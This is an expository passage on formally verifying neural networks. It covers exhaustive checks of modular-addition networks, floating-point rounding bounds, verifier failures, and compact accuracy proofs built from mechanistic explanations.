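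*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading verifiers on standard problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits like those in the example with branch and bound, and tightens the limits by adjusting the slopes of the lines. It can handle transformers as well as simpler networks.

The competition also had to address the difference between real and machine arithmetic. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to violate a problem's constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a claim while another found a "counterexample" to it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and a fixed reference program recomputes the network's output. Ladner and colleagues point out that this program also rounds, whereas many verifiers' proofs implicitly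 assume real arithmetic, so a proof of a very small margin may not hold for the outputs a computer calculates.

For addition modulo 113, claim 1 doesn't need a verifier, because its 12,769 separate inputs can be tested one by one. A verifier would be more useful for claim 4, where it could, for example, bound the logits for every mixture of the one-hot vectors for 3 and 4.

### The gap between a model and its interpretable replacement

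Researchers have begun to use verifiers on explanations of language models. Such explanations often describe a replacement network, which approximates part of the model but has features that people can label. For example, a sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's internal state from a small number of active features, and a transcoder reproduces the output of one of the model's layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the worst-case gap between a replacement network and the part of the model it approximates. This gap is the largest difference in any coordinate over a set of internal states.

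They built these sets from sentences and their paraphrases. For each sentence, they ran the model on the variants, recorded its internal state at one word in a given layer, and took the smallest box containing all the recorded states. An attack then searched the box for a point with a large gap, which gives a lower bound on the worst case. A verifier searched for the smallest upper bound it could prove, halving its target after each success and doubling it after each failure until it had bracketed that bound.

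The table shows the median limits for a sparse autoencoder in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model.

| Change to the sentence | Gap found by the attack | Largest gap the verifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All content words before the chosen word replaced | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

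The median of the true worst-case gaps lies between the two numbers. The larger number is about four times the smaller in the first row and ten times in the last, so the proof becomes less informative as the changes get larger. This autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and the verifier has to allow for every feature that might be among them. It cannot determine whether about 5,300 features are among the 32 in the first row, and in the last row this is true of nearly all 131,072.

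In GPT-2, the gap grows in later layers. The gaps that the attack finds also grow, so loose proofs alone do not explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff argue that the later layers may be too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully. Since every gap in the table is above zero, the replacement cannot exactly equal the model throughout the box. But the box includes points between and around the recorded states, and perhaps no real sentence produces the ones with the largest gaps.

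They then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder, adding the size of the verified gap to its training penalty. This lowered the upper limit by about 90 per cent and cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But for very small boxes, with a radius of 0.01 in every coordinate, the median upper limit rose from 11 to 30, perhaps because the retrained autoencoder is slightly less accurate on unaltered sentences.

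A small gap also does not guarantee a stable interpretation. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be verified to stay among the strongest throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to the language model, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

These results apply to one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every state leaving one layer falls inside the box assumed for the next. For the GPT-2 autoencoder in layer 6, the boxes are still about five times too small for this. The guarantees therefore cover the boxes that Ladner and Althoff chose, but not yet every state that the original sentences could lead to.

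### Circuits that come with a proof

A verifier can also help find an explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to find circuits in image classifiers. They start with the whole network and try to remove one part at a time. After each removal, they pair the remaining circuit with a full copy of the network, give both the same input, and use the verifier to try to prove that their logits differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The proof has to cover all images within a small distance of the given ones. If the verifier cannot prove this, they keep the part.

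They compared this with the usual method, which checks the tolerance only on sample images. The table shows averages over 100 batches of images for each task. A circuit "holds" if it stays within the tolerance on the whole continuous set.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold | Average parts kept, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
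| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold, because the search keeps only changes that the verifier has approved. Few of the sampled circuits do, although they had passed their own test. The proved circuits are only slightly larger, but finding them takes thousands of times as long.

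Removing a part also means putting some value in its place, usually zero or an average. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that required the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every combination of replacement values that a continuous set of images could produce. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard. For small networks, then, a verifier can cover a whole range of interventions in one proof, which improves on the certified averages in Asiaee's experiments.

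Even when a circuit matches a network's output on every input, another circuit that shares none of its components can match it too. In a toy example from the same paper, six components each compute a bit from two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Their combined output always equals x₂. The first component alone gives this output on all four possible inputs, and so do the second and fourth together.

In *Certified Circuits* (2026), "certified" means that the search would find the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the data. This guarantees that the circuit is stable, but does not limit how far its output can be from the model's.

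*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to an exact claim. It checks whether a circuit makes the same decision as a written program on every input in a stated set, using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied. The solver can directly check small circuits that it can represent. For harder ones, it checks a simpler substitute, and the result applies to the circuit itself only if the substitute and the circuit also agree on every input.

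## Checking every input

For addition modulo 113, a program can run the network on all 12,769 input pairs, so no solver or substitute is needed. This check settles claim 1, that every answer is right, for one set of weights on one machine.

### The procedure

1. Save the weights to a file and stop training. Publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that others can confirm they have the same weights.
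2. Fix the number format, the processor, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the machine processes together. Also fix a rule for ties. The strictest rule counts a tie as a wrong answer.
3. Run the network on every pair from (0, 0) to (112, 112), including the pairs used in training.
4. Compute (a + b) mod 113 separately, in whole-number arithmetic, and compare it with the network's answer.
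5. Record the number of wrong answers, the smallest margin and the pair on which it occurs.

The number of wrong answers is more informative than a percentage, because a network can get up to six of 12,769 pairs wrong and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100.0 per cent.

Claim 1 is a list of 12,769 statements, one of which is that the highest logit for 100 and 50 is the one for 37. Running the network on every pair settles the whole claim. The tester draws nothing at random, so there is no sampling error for a p-value to describe. The result can still be wrong for other reasons, such as a hardware fault or a bug that makes the program skip some pairs. To guard against bugs, the tester can count the distinct pairs the program visited, and deliberately damage a copy of the network to see whether the program reports the errors.

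Some researchers have nearly done this check already. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes networks trained on every pair in the table, so their training accuracy covers every input if it is computed with the final weights.

An exhaustive check can also refute the claim. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers. Over all possible sequences, the networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent, or about 13,400 wrong answers per network. That figure has no margin of error, and it shows that a typical network in the group does not compute the maximum exactly.

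### How the cost grows

The total computation is the number of inputs times the computation for one run. For the network of Nanda and colleagues, one run takes roughly 280,000 multiplications, so the whole table takes about 3.5 billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. The times below assume a machine that runs a million inputs per second.

| Task | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo 59 | 59² = 3,481 | 0.003 seconds |
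| Adding modulo 113 | 113² = 12,769 | 0.013 seconds |
| Combining two permutations of five objects | 120² = 14,400 | 0.014 seconds |
| Finding the largest of four numbers below 64 | 64⁴ = 16,777,216 | 17 seconds |
| Adding two numbers of up to ten digits | (10¹⁰)² = 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

Doubling the modulus only quadruples the number of pairs to check. Lengthening the inputs adds far more computation. Adding one number to each sequence in the maximum task multiplies the number of sequences by 64, and adding one digit to both numbers in a sum multiplies the number of pairs by 100.

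Checking every ten-digit addition is just about physically possible, though nobody is likely to do it. If Ganesan's five-parameter transformer needs 10,000 operations per sum, checking all 10²⁰ sums would take 10²⁴ operations. That is about three times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3, based on a comparison by Gross and colleagues.

Knowing something about the network's design can reduce the number of inputs to check. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network for modulus 59 that always gives its two inputs equal attention. The network adds the lists for a and b together before doing anything else with them, so in exact arithmetic swapping a and b changes nothing, and checking 1,770 of the 3,481 pairs is enough. The printed logits can still differ in the last digit after a swap, because the program first adds a position-dependent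 list to each input and rounds the results. Proving claim 1 for the printed answers therefore requires running all 3,481 pairs.

Ordinary addition could require far fewer checks. If someone proved that each digit of a network's answer depends only on the two digits above it and an incoming carry, there would be 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to check per position. That proof would have to come from the weights, because running examples cannot rule out other dependences.

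### The same weights on different machines

The result of machine arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so the 1 is lost when it is added to 2²⁴, and the result is 0. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and also in 32-bit arithmetic if the program subtracts before it adds the 1.

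A network's logits are long sums, and different machines add the terms in different orders, which can slightly change the result. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check other people's network computations, lists parallel sums, software that merges several operations into one, and changes in how the processor schedules its work among the causes. Even the same machine can therefore produce slightly different logits on two runs.

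The number format can matter just as much. Two of the hand-built transformers on Papailiopoulos's leaderboard use 64-bit arithmetic, and one of them multiplies digits by powers of ten. A ten-digit number needs up to 34 binary digits, so a network with the same weights might not add correctly in 32-bit arithmetic.

Strictly, an exhaustive check proves claim 1 only for the run tested. On a machine that always uses the same order of operations, the result also holds for every later run. Extending it to other machines, or to real arithmetic, requires a bound on the rounding error.

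### From printed logits to real numbers

Rounding to 32 bits changes a number by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose a logit is the sum of 512 products, one for each hidden unit. Each product goes through one rounding when the program computes it and at most 511 more as the program adds up the sum. The error per product is therefore at most about 512 × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁵ of its size, which gives the standard bound

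|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ × (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |p₅₁₂|).

This holds for any order of addition, since each product goes through at most 511 additions. It assumes that no number becomes too large or too small for the format, and that the processor really uses 32 bits. Some graphics processors shorten 32-bit numbers before multiplying them, which makes the error much larger.

The bound depends on the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be far larger than the logit when positive and negative products cancel. If that sum is 1,000, the error is at most about 0.03, whether the logit is 900 or 2.

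The hidden units' values also contain rounding errors from earlier steps. If the value of unit i is off by at most eᵢ and its weight in the logit is vᵢ, it adds at most |vᵢ|eᵢ to the logit's error. ReLU never makes an error larger, because replacing negative numbers with zero cannot move two numbers further apart. The attention heads also compute exponentials, and the error bound for these depends on the accuracy the software guarantees.

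Let B be the total bound on the rounding error in a logit. By the margin argument used earlier for residuals, a recorded margin of more than 2B means that the right answer also has the highest logit in real arithmetic. If every pair has such a margin, the exhaustive check proves the real-number version of claim 1. If every margin is more than 4B, which allows for rounding on both machines, the check also proves the claim for any other machine that meets the same assumptions.

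Trained networks often have margins much larger than their rounding error. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the margin on the held-out pairs is at least 6.1. Rounding in the final steps alone could reverse an answer only if the absolute values of the products added up to tens of thousands.

If the margin is too small, the tester can repeat the check in 64-bit arithmetic, where the factor for 512 products falls to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The tester can also use interval arithmetic, which always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the exact logit must lie between the two limits. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied, an even simpler method is to calculate the logits as exact fractions, without rounding. This is possible because the network's attention is constant, so its logits involve only addition, multiplication and ReLU.

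Researchers do not always take this last step. Gross and colleagues describe the two error estimates that would connect their machine calculations to real numbers, but leave them to future work. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with software that lets a single definition of a network use real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. The software runs inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so a theorem and a calculation can refer to the same network. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors, a limit that George and colleagues make explicit.

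### Verified networks that failed

Verifiers that ignore rounding have given false guarantees. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such guarantees from MIPVerify, which was supposed to prove that no small change to an image could alter a classifier's answer. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove this, found the altered image that came closest to changing the answer, and then randomly changed its pixel values by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

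They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled out that error. The success rate ranged from 8 in 64 on one implementation to 32 in 64 on another, which used a faster but less accurate method of calculation. All these failures involved very small margins, the largest being 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ before the random nudges.

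Szász and colleagues showed that the difference between machines can be much larger in a network designed to produce it. They added a few hidden units to a classifier of handwritten digits. One of these units computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result determines whether the network answers normally or gives wrong answers. With the same weights, one version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's answers depended on the order of addition. On one graphics processor setup, it scored 0.11 per cent when given images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

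All eight verifiers, tested in ten configurations, missed the unit that detects the number format and the hardest of the three units that detect the order of addition. The second of these units caused no wrong answers on any machine tested, so the failure the verifiers missed there is a possible one.

This example shows why a tester should calculate the rounding bound, even though ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a unit. The absolute values in 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ add up to more than 33 million, so the bound for two additions allows an error of about 4, which is larger than the correct result of 1. The bound would reveal this problem, which a tester could miss by looking only at the margins on one machine.

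One way to avoid rounding is to use whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's weights and internal values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the machine's error is less than half the smallest possible step in the result, rounding to the nearest step recovers the exact value.

### Checking the formula on every input

The same loop over all pairs can test claim 2, that the logits equal the formula, and claim 3, that the internal steps satisfy the identities. The program calculates the residual for each pair and keeps the largest.

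We can test Claim 2 without fitting the coefficients. The formula depends only on a + b − c modulo 113, so the 1,442,897 logits fall into 113 groups of 12,769, and the logits within each group should be equal. If two logits in the same group differ by more than rounding can explain, the formula is wrong for every choice of frequencies and coefficients.

One of these groups contains the logits of the right answers. To distinguish between two algorithms, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures how this logit varies in networks that add modulo 31. It compares the variation among pairs with the same difference a − b to the total variation, and gets ratios from 0.976 to 0.990. A network that followed the formula exactly would give the right answer the same logit on every pair, so in exact arithmetic there would be no variation to compare.

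The published fits of Nanda and colleagues show that claims 2 and 3 are false as exact statements for their network, even though it answers every held-out pair correctly. For claim 3, the fits also give a minimum for the largest residual, because it cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square residual. For example, one quantity at frequency 14 should equal 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). That wave has a variance of 44.1²/2, or about 972, which is 93.2 per cent of the quantity's variance. The remaining 6.8 per cent is about 71, and its square root is 8.4, so the quantity misses the wave by 8.4 or more on at least one pair. The same calculation gives 6.2 for the best of the ten quantities, the sine at frequency 52.

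Rounding could explain a residual of 8.4 only if the absolute products in the sum added up to about 275,000. The test should use the hidden-layer directions that the output matrices use to compute the logits, as Nanda and colleagues did, because another combination of hidden units might fit the wave better without affecting the logits.

Other papers compare internal quantities with a formula on every pair but do not report the largest residual. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots the input to one hidden unit over all pairs next to the predicted wave and calls the result a "near-perfect match". *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* makes the stronger claim that all but one frequency in the weights of each hidden unit "vanish" in its trained networks. This cannot be exactly true for stored weights and modulus 113, because the weights are rational numbers.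 Reporting the largest residual would show how close to zero the other frequencies are.

Claim 1 is that certain margins are positive, which a calculation with a known error bound can prove. Claims 2 and 3 are that certain residuals are exactly zero. If a computed residual is larger than the rounding bound, the claim is false. If it is smaller, the true value could be zero or merely tiny, and calculating with more digits would narrow the range of possible values but never reduce it to a single value. Proving claims 2 and 3 therefore requires exact fractions or algebra.

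### What remains unknown

An exhaustive check of the answers does not identify the algorithm, since a look-up table would pass it too.

The result also applies to only one set of weights. Retraining from a different starting point or converting the weights to 16 bits produces a new network that needs its own check, although checking tables this small is quick. The result does not extend to other moduli or to inputs outside the table, such as a mixture of the vectors for 3 and 4.

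Yip and colleagues write that evaluating a network's hidden layer on every input provides "zero understanding" of how the layer works. Someone who only needs correct sums can do without that understanding, and the exhaustive check is better evidence for them than any explanation of the network. An explanation matters to someone who wants to know why the answers are right, or whose task has too many inputs to run. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers below 64, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, so any proof has to deal with many sequences at once.

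## Proving an accuracy bound from the weights

Gross and colleagues use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Their method, which they call a compact proof, handles many sequences at once and takes far less computation than running every input.

### A theorem and a calculation

A compact proof starts from a procedure that takes a network's weights and returns a number. A theorem, proved once for all possible weights, states that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the procedure on a particular network completes the proof. If the result is 0.95, that network answers at least 95 per cent of the inputs correctly.

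An exhaustive check fits this description. It counts the right answers, so its bound equals the true accuracy, but the calculation is long. A procedure that always returns 0 also satisfies the theorem and takes almost no time, but researchers call its bound vacuous because accuracy can never be below 0. Useful compact proofs take less computation than an exhaustive check and give a bound above 0.

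The explanation of the network guides the choice of procedure, but the theorem does not assume that the explanation is true. The procedure calculates the explained part of the network and sets everything else to the values that would reduce accuracy the most. An ordinary ablation experiment replaces the unexplained parts with something neutral, such as zero or an average. If the explanation is wrong, the unexplained part is large and the bound is low but still true.

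Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead of every other by at least 5. If the procedure proves that the unexplained part never changes this lead by more than 3, the answer is certainly right. If it proves only a limit of 6, it has to count the answer as wrong, even if the real change is never more than 1.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on the 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks have one attention head and no hidden layer, and they produce their answer at the position of the last number.

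The head gives each number a score and then an attention weight proportional to e raised to that score. The score rises by about 1.24 on average for each increase of 1 in the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to their weights. A number with all the weight would raise its own logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the average other logit. The last number also affects the logits through a direct connection, but that effect is typically only about 2.5.

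When the largest number is much larger than the others, it gets nearly all the weight. With 40 and three 39s, however, 40 gets only 53 per cent of the weight, and the 39s share the other 47. At average values, the logit for 40 is only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 39, and the direct connection could push the logit for 39 above it. Copying also fails for most numbers below about 7. This matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

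The explanation therefore does not rule out mistakes, and the exhaustive check found about 13,400 per network among the 16.8 million sequences. A random test of 1,000 sequences would have about a 45 per cent chance (0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding none.

### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The main step in the proof shows that checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other) is enough to cover all sequences. For example, if the network outputs 50 for both (30, 30, 50, 20) and (10, 10, 50, 20), it must also output 50 for (30, 10, 50, 20).

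The reason is that attention computes a weighted average. Take any wrong answer and consider its lead over the right one, which is negative when the network prefers the right answer. The head's contribution to this lead is a fraction N/D, where D is the total weight and N is the weighted sum of what each number contributes. Let N₁/D₁ be the fraction for the sequence with two 30s and N₂/D₂ the fraction for the sequence with two 10s. If position has no effect, the mixed sequence has one 30 and one 10, so its N is halfway between N₁ and N₂ and its D is halfway between D₁ and D₂. Its fraction is therefore

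(N₁ + N₂)/(D₁ + D₂),

which always lies between N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂. The direct connection adds the same amount in all three cases, because the last number is the same. If the wrong answer is behind in both of the simpler sequences, it is also behind in the mixed one. The position of a number does have a small effect, and the proof sets this to its worst value.

This leaves about 179,000 cases, and tables calculated in advance make each one quick to check. The procedure then counts how many full sequences the successful cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. The 50 can be in any of the first three positions, and the other two hold numbers below 50. If 45 of the 50 smaller numbers pass, the proof covers every sequence built from those 45, which is 3 × 45² = 6,075 of the 7,500 possible sequences. The proof leaves out every sequence containing a number that fails, including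 those the network gets right.

Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values. On average, it proves that the network's answer is right for 95.31 per cent of sequences, or about 16 million. A compact proof can therefore establish an exact claim, though only for part of the table. The guarantee applies to specific sequences, whereas a random sample supports only a statement about the overall error rate.

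### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues built 102 such procedures and ran them on all 151 networks. The table shows a selection, with the number of operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
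| Sub-cubic, with unrelated worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on errors in the attention scores | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on errors in the direct connection | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. Like the other proofs in the table, it ignores rounding, so it strictly applies only to real-number arithmetic.

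The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers. It relies on the finding that small numbers get little attention, so their exact values hardly matter. For each combination of largest and last number, the proof assumes that every other smaller number is at least a certain distance below the largest, usually 1 to 5. It then assumes that these smaller numbers have the most harmful effect possible for any number in that range. If a sequence has a smaller number closer than that to the largest, the proof counts it as wrong. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9 per cent of sequences as wrong. Finding the best distances can take longer than running the network on every sequence, but the proof only has to record them and check that they work.

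Much of the remaining loss arises because the procedure, like interval arithmetic, finds the worst case of each term separately, even when the terms depend on the same number. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising. Without this correction, the bound falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

The bound in the last row of the table amounts to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. These are probably sequences of four equal numbers, for which the proof does not need to compare attention weights. The same networks get 99.92 per cent of answers right, so a low bound gives little information about a network's true accuracy.

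A low bound can still be evidence about the explanation. One version of the proof approximates the table of attention scores by its strongest component, in which the score depends almost entirely on the number being attended to. This component is about 620 times as strong as the next, but the ratio varies between networks. Networks with a higher ratio fit the explanation better and tended to get higher bounds. The ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. The relationship reverses across different kinds of proof, where the shortest proofs use the most explanation but give lower bounds because they also discard the most detail.

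The proof reduces computation much more for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent. For 20 numbers, the proof took under two minutes, while running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The researchers estimated the true accuracy from samples at 99.5 per cent. The proof leaves 11.6 per cent of the 64²⁰ sequences undecided, but an exhaustive check could not decide a share comparable to the one the proof covers.

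### Why small errors compound

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest components from each matrix, because these are easy to handle exactly, and were left with four matrices that look like noise. The proof needs a limit on how much the product of these remaining matrices can change one attention score relative to another.

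In the network they examined most closely, the true maximum is 1.85. Raising the attended number by 1 raises the score by about 6.9 on the same scale, so the leftovers hardly matter. The table shows the limit that each method can prove, and the last column gives the increase in the attended number that would change the score by as much as that limit.

| Method | Limit | Equivalent increase in the number |
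|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Limit each row's effect, after multiplying some of the matrices | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Find the most that the finished product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Multiply the largest stretches of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Limit each row's effect, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 396 |

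The four matrices stretch vectors by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the product of the matrices stretches no vector by more than 7.6. It could reach 30 only if the vector that each matrix stretches most came out in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. That doesn't happen in these networks, but the only way the researchers know to show this is to multiply the matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

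The choice of method greatly affects the bound. When the proof also simplifies the direct connection, the row method that multiplies some of the matrices together gives an accuracy bound of 63.5 per cent for this network, compared with 29.3 per cent for the row method that takes them one at a time.

Deeper networks multiply more matrices, so the problem gets worse with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise does not build up. In that case, understanding the network's algorithm better would not help, because the noise contains no algorithm.

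### How the hidden layer adds angles

The networks in these experiments lack the hidden layer that does most of the computation in modular addition. Yip and colleagues extended the method to such a layer in their network for modulus 59. Earlier researchers had described the waves entering and leaving the hidden layer, but they knew how the two were connected only from running every input.

Let w = 2πk/59 for a key frequency k. Most of the 512 hidden units respond almost entirely to one frequency, and each has its own phase φ, which shifts its wave around the circle. Because the network gives a and b equal attention, the unit receives the average of two waves:

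½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for all units with this frequency. If it is positive, we can move it outside the ReLU, because multiplying a number by a positive factor before applying ReLU gives the same result as multiplying afterward.

Yip and colleagues found a simple pattern in the output weights. A unit with phase φ affects the logit for answer c roughly in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. Apart from the common factor, the units with this frequency therefore add

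Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) cos(wc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit for c, where uᵢ is the strength of unit i. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum is then like the area of many thin rectangles under a curve, which approximates the integral of the same expression over all phases from −π to π.

The integral has an exact value. Substituting θ = φ + w(a + b)/2 turns the first cosine into cos θ, which ReLU replaces with zero except between −π/2 and π/2. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which equals

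cos(2θ)cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin(2θ)sin(w(a + b − c)).

The sine part cancels, because its values for θ and −θ have opposite signs. The cosine part leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔. The result is

⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

the wave that the Fourier algorithm requires. If the common factor is negative, the result is the same, because shifting φ by half a turn reverses the sign of the first cosine and leaves the second unchanged.

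In this account, the network adds a wave in a to a wave in b, applies ReLU and sums over the hidden units, without multiplying the two waves. The common factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| remains in the sum. The claimed logit formula does not contain this factor, although weaker waves in the hidden units largely compensate for it in the logits.

A sum over a finite number of units also differs from the integral. The identity is a theorem about the integral, so even an idealised network of 128 units with equal strengths and perfectly even phases would only approximate the identity. The error would be at most about 0.04 per cent of the wave's peak.

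### Bounding the error without running the inputs

To limit the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part contributes nothing to the integral, and two small tables can describe it because it is the sum of a term for a and a term for b. The remaining curve, |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| cos(wc + 2φ), has a slope never steeper than 2.

Each hidden unit corresponds to a rectangle under this curve, with a width proportional to the unit's strength and a height equal to the curve's value at the unit's phase. At a distance x from that phase, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. For a rectangle of width u centred on its phase, the total error is therefore at most u²/2. An off-centre rectangle has a larger error bound, which is just as easy to calculate.

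The limit on the slope is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass over the hidden units covers all inputs. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of units, so the whole check takes time at most linear in the number of weights. A further term accounts for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

The table compares the proved limits with the actual errors, which the researchers found by running the network on every input. Both are relative to the average size of the integral.

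| Key frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Replacing the integral with zero would give a relative error of 1, so a limit below 1 shows that the explanation contributes something. But the proved limits are about 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Much of this gap comes from the method. Even for 128 perfectly even units, it would prove a limit of about 0.18, although the actual error would be below 0.001. The method adds up the largest possible error of every rectangle, but overestimates partly cancel neighboring underestimates. Yip and colleagues do not yet know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

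These limits do not prove that any answer is right. Suppose that the four frequencies contribute equally, that nothing else affects the logits, and that a = b, so that the common factor is 1 for every frequency. If each wave peaks at 1, the ideal margin is about 2.11, and the answer is right as long as the errors of the four waves add up to less than half of that, or about 1.06. The actual errors add up to about 0.10, about a tenth of that threshold, but the proved limits add up to about 1.41, which is too high to guarantee the right answer. In the real network, the proof would also have to cover several smaller terms that Yip and colleagues leave out, including the direct connection past the hidden layer.

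Yip and colleagues trained their networks until every answer was right, and running the 3,481 pairs is enough to confirm this. The linear-time limit instead tests whether the explanation accounts for what the hidden layer does. This test uses the weights, not the outputs that the explanation is meant to predict.

### Results from 151 training runs

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of them, every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 units were exceptions. Of those 100 networks, 78 closely followed the rule that the output phase is twice the input phase at all key frequencies, but only 54 met the researchers' standard for evenly spread phases.

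The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies between them. For 295 of these, or 82 per cent, the sum over hidden units was close to the integral, with actual errors below 0.1. The median proved limit in this group was 47 per cent of the average size of the integral, slightly better than the best figure in the table. In 99 per cent of the cases, the limit was below the error from replacing the integral with zero.

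The explanation therefore applies to many networks, but these percentages describe a selected group, because Yip and colleagues first excluded 51 networks and then the 63 frequencies with larger errors. A researcher would have to check a new network's weights before applying the explanation to it.

### Proofs from automatically found features

Researchers worked out all of these proofs by hand for one task and one design. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build compact proofs automatically. It uses crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe the activity of several layers with a single set of features. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

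The recipe goes through the model layer by layer and limits the gap between the model's real internal state and the state that the crosscoder describes. Let K be the most by which a layer can enlarge a difference between two states. If the gap is at most ε before the layer, it is at most

Kε + δ

afterwards, where δ is the new error that arises because the features themselves do not pass through the layer exactly as the crosscoder predicts. These errors compound as they do in the attention scores. If K were 2 in every layer, the limit after 12 layers would be 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 times δ.

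Much of δ comes from interactions between features. To keep the calculation short, the proof describes each hidden unit by the single feature that affects it most and counts the effect of all other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30 per cent of the total effect on a unit, so most of the effect counts as error.

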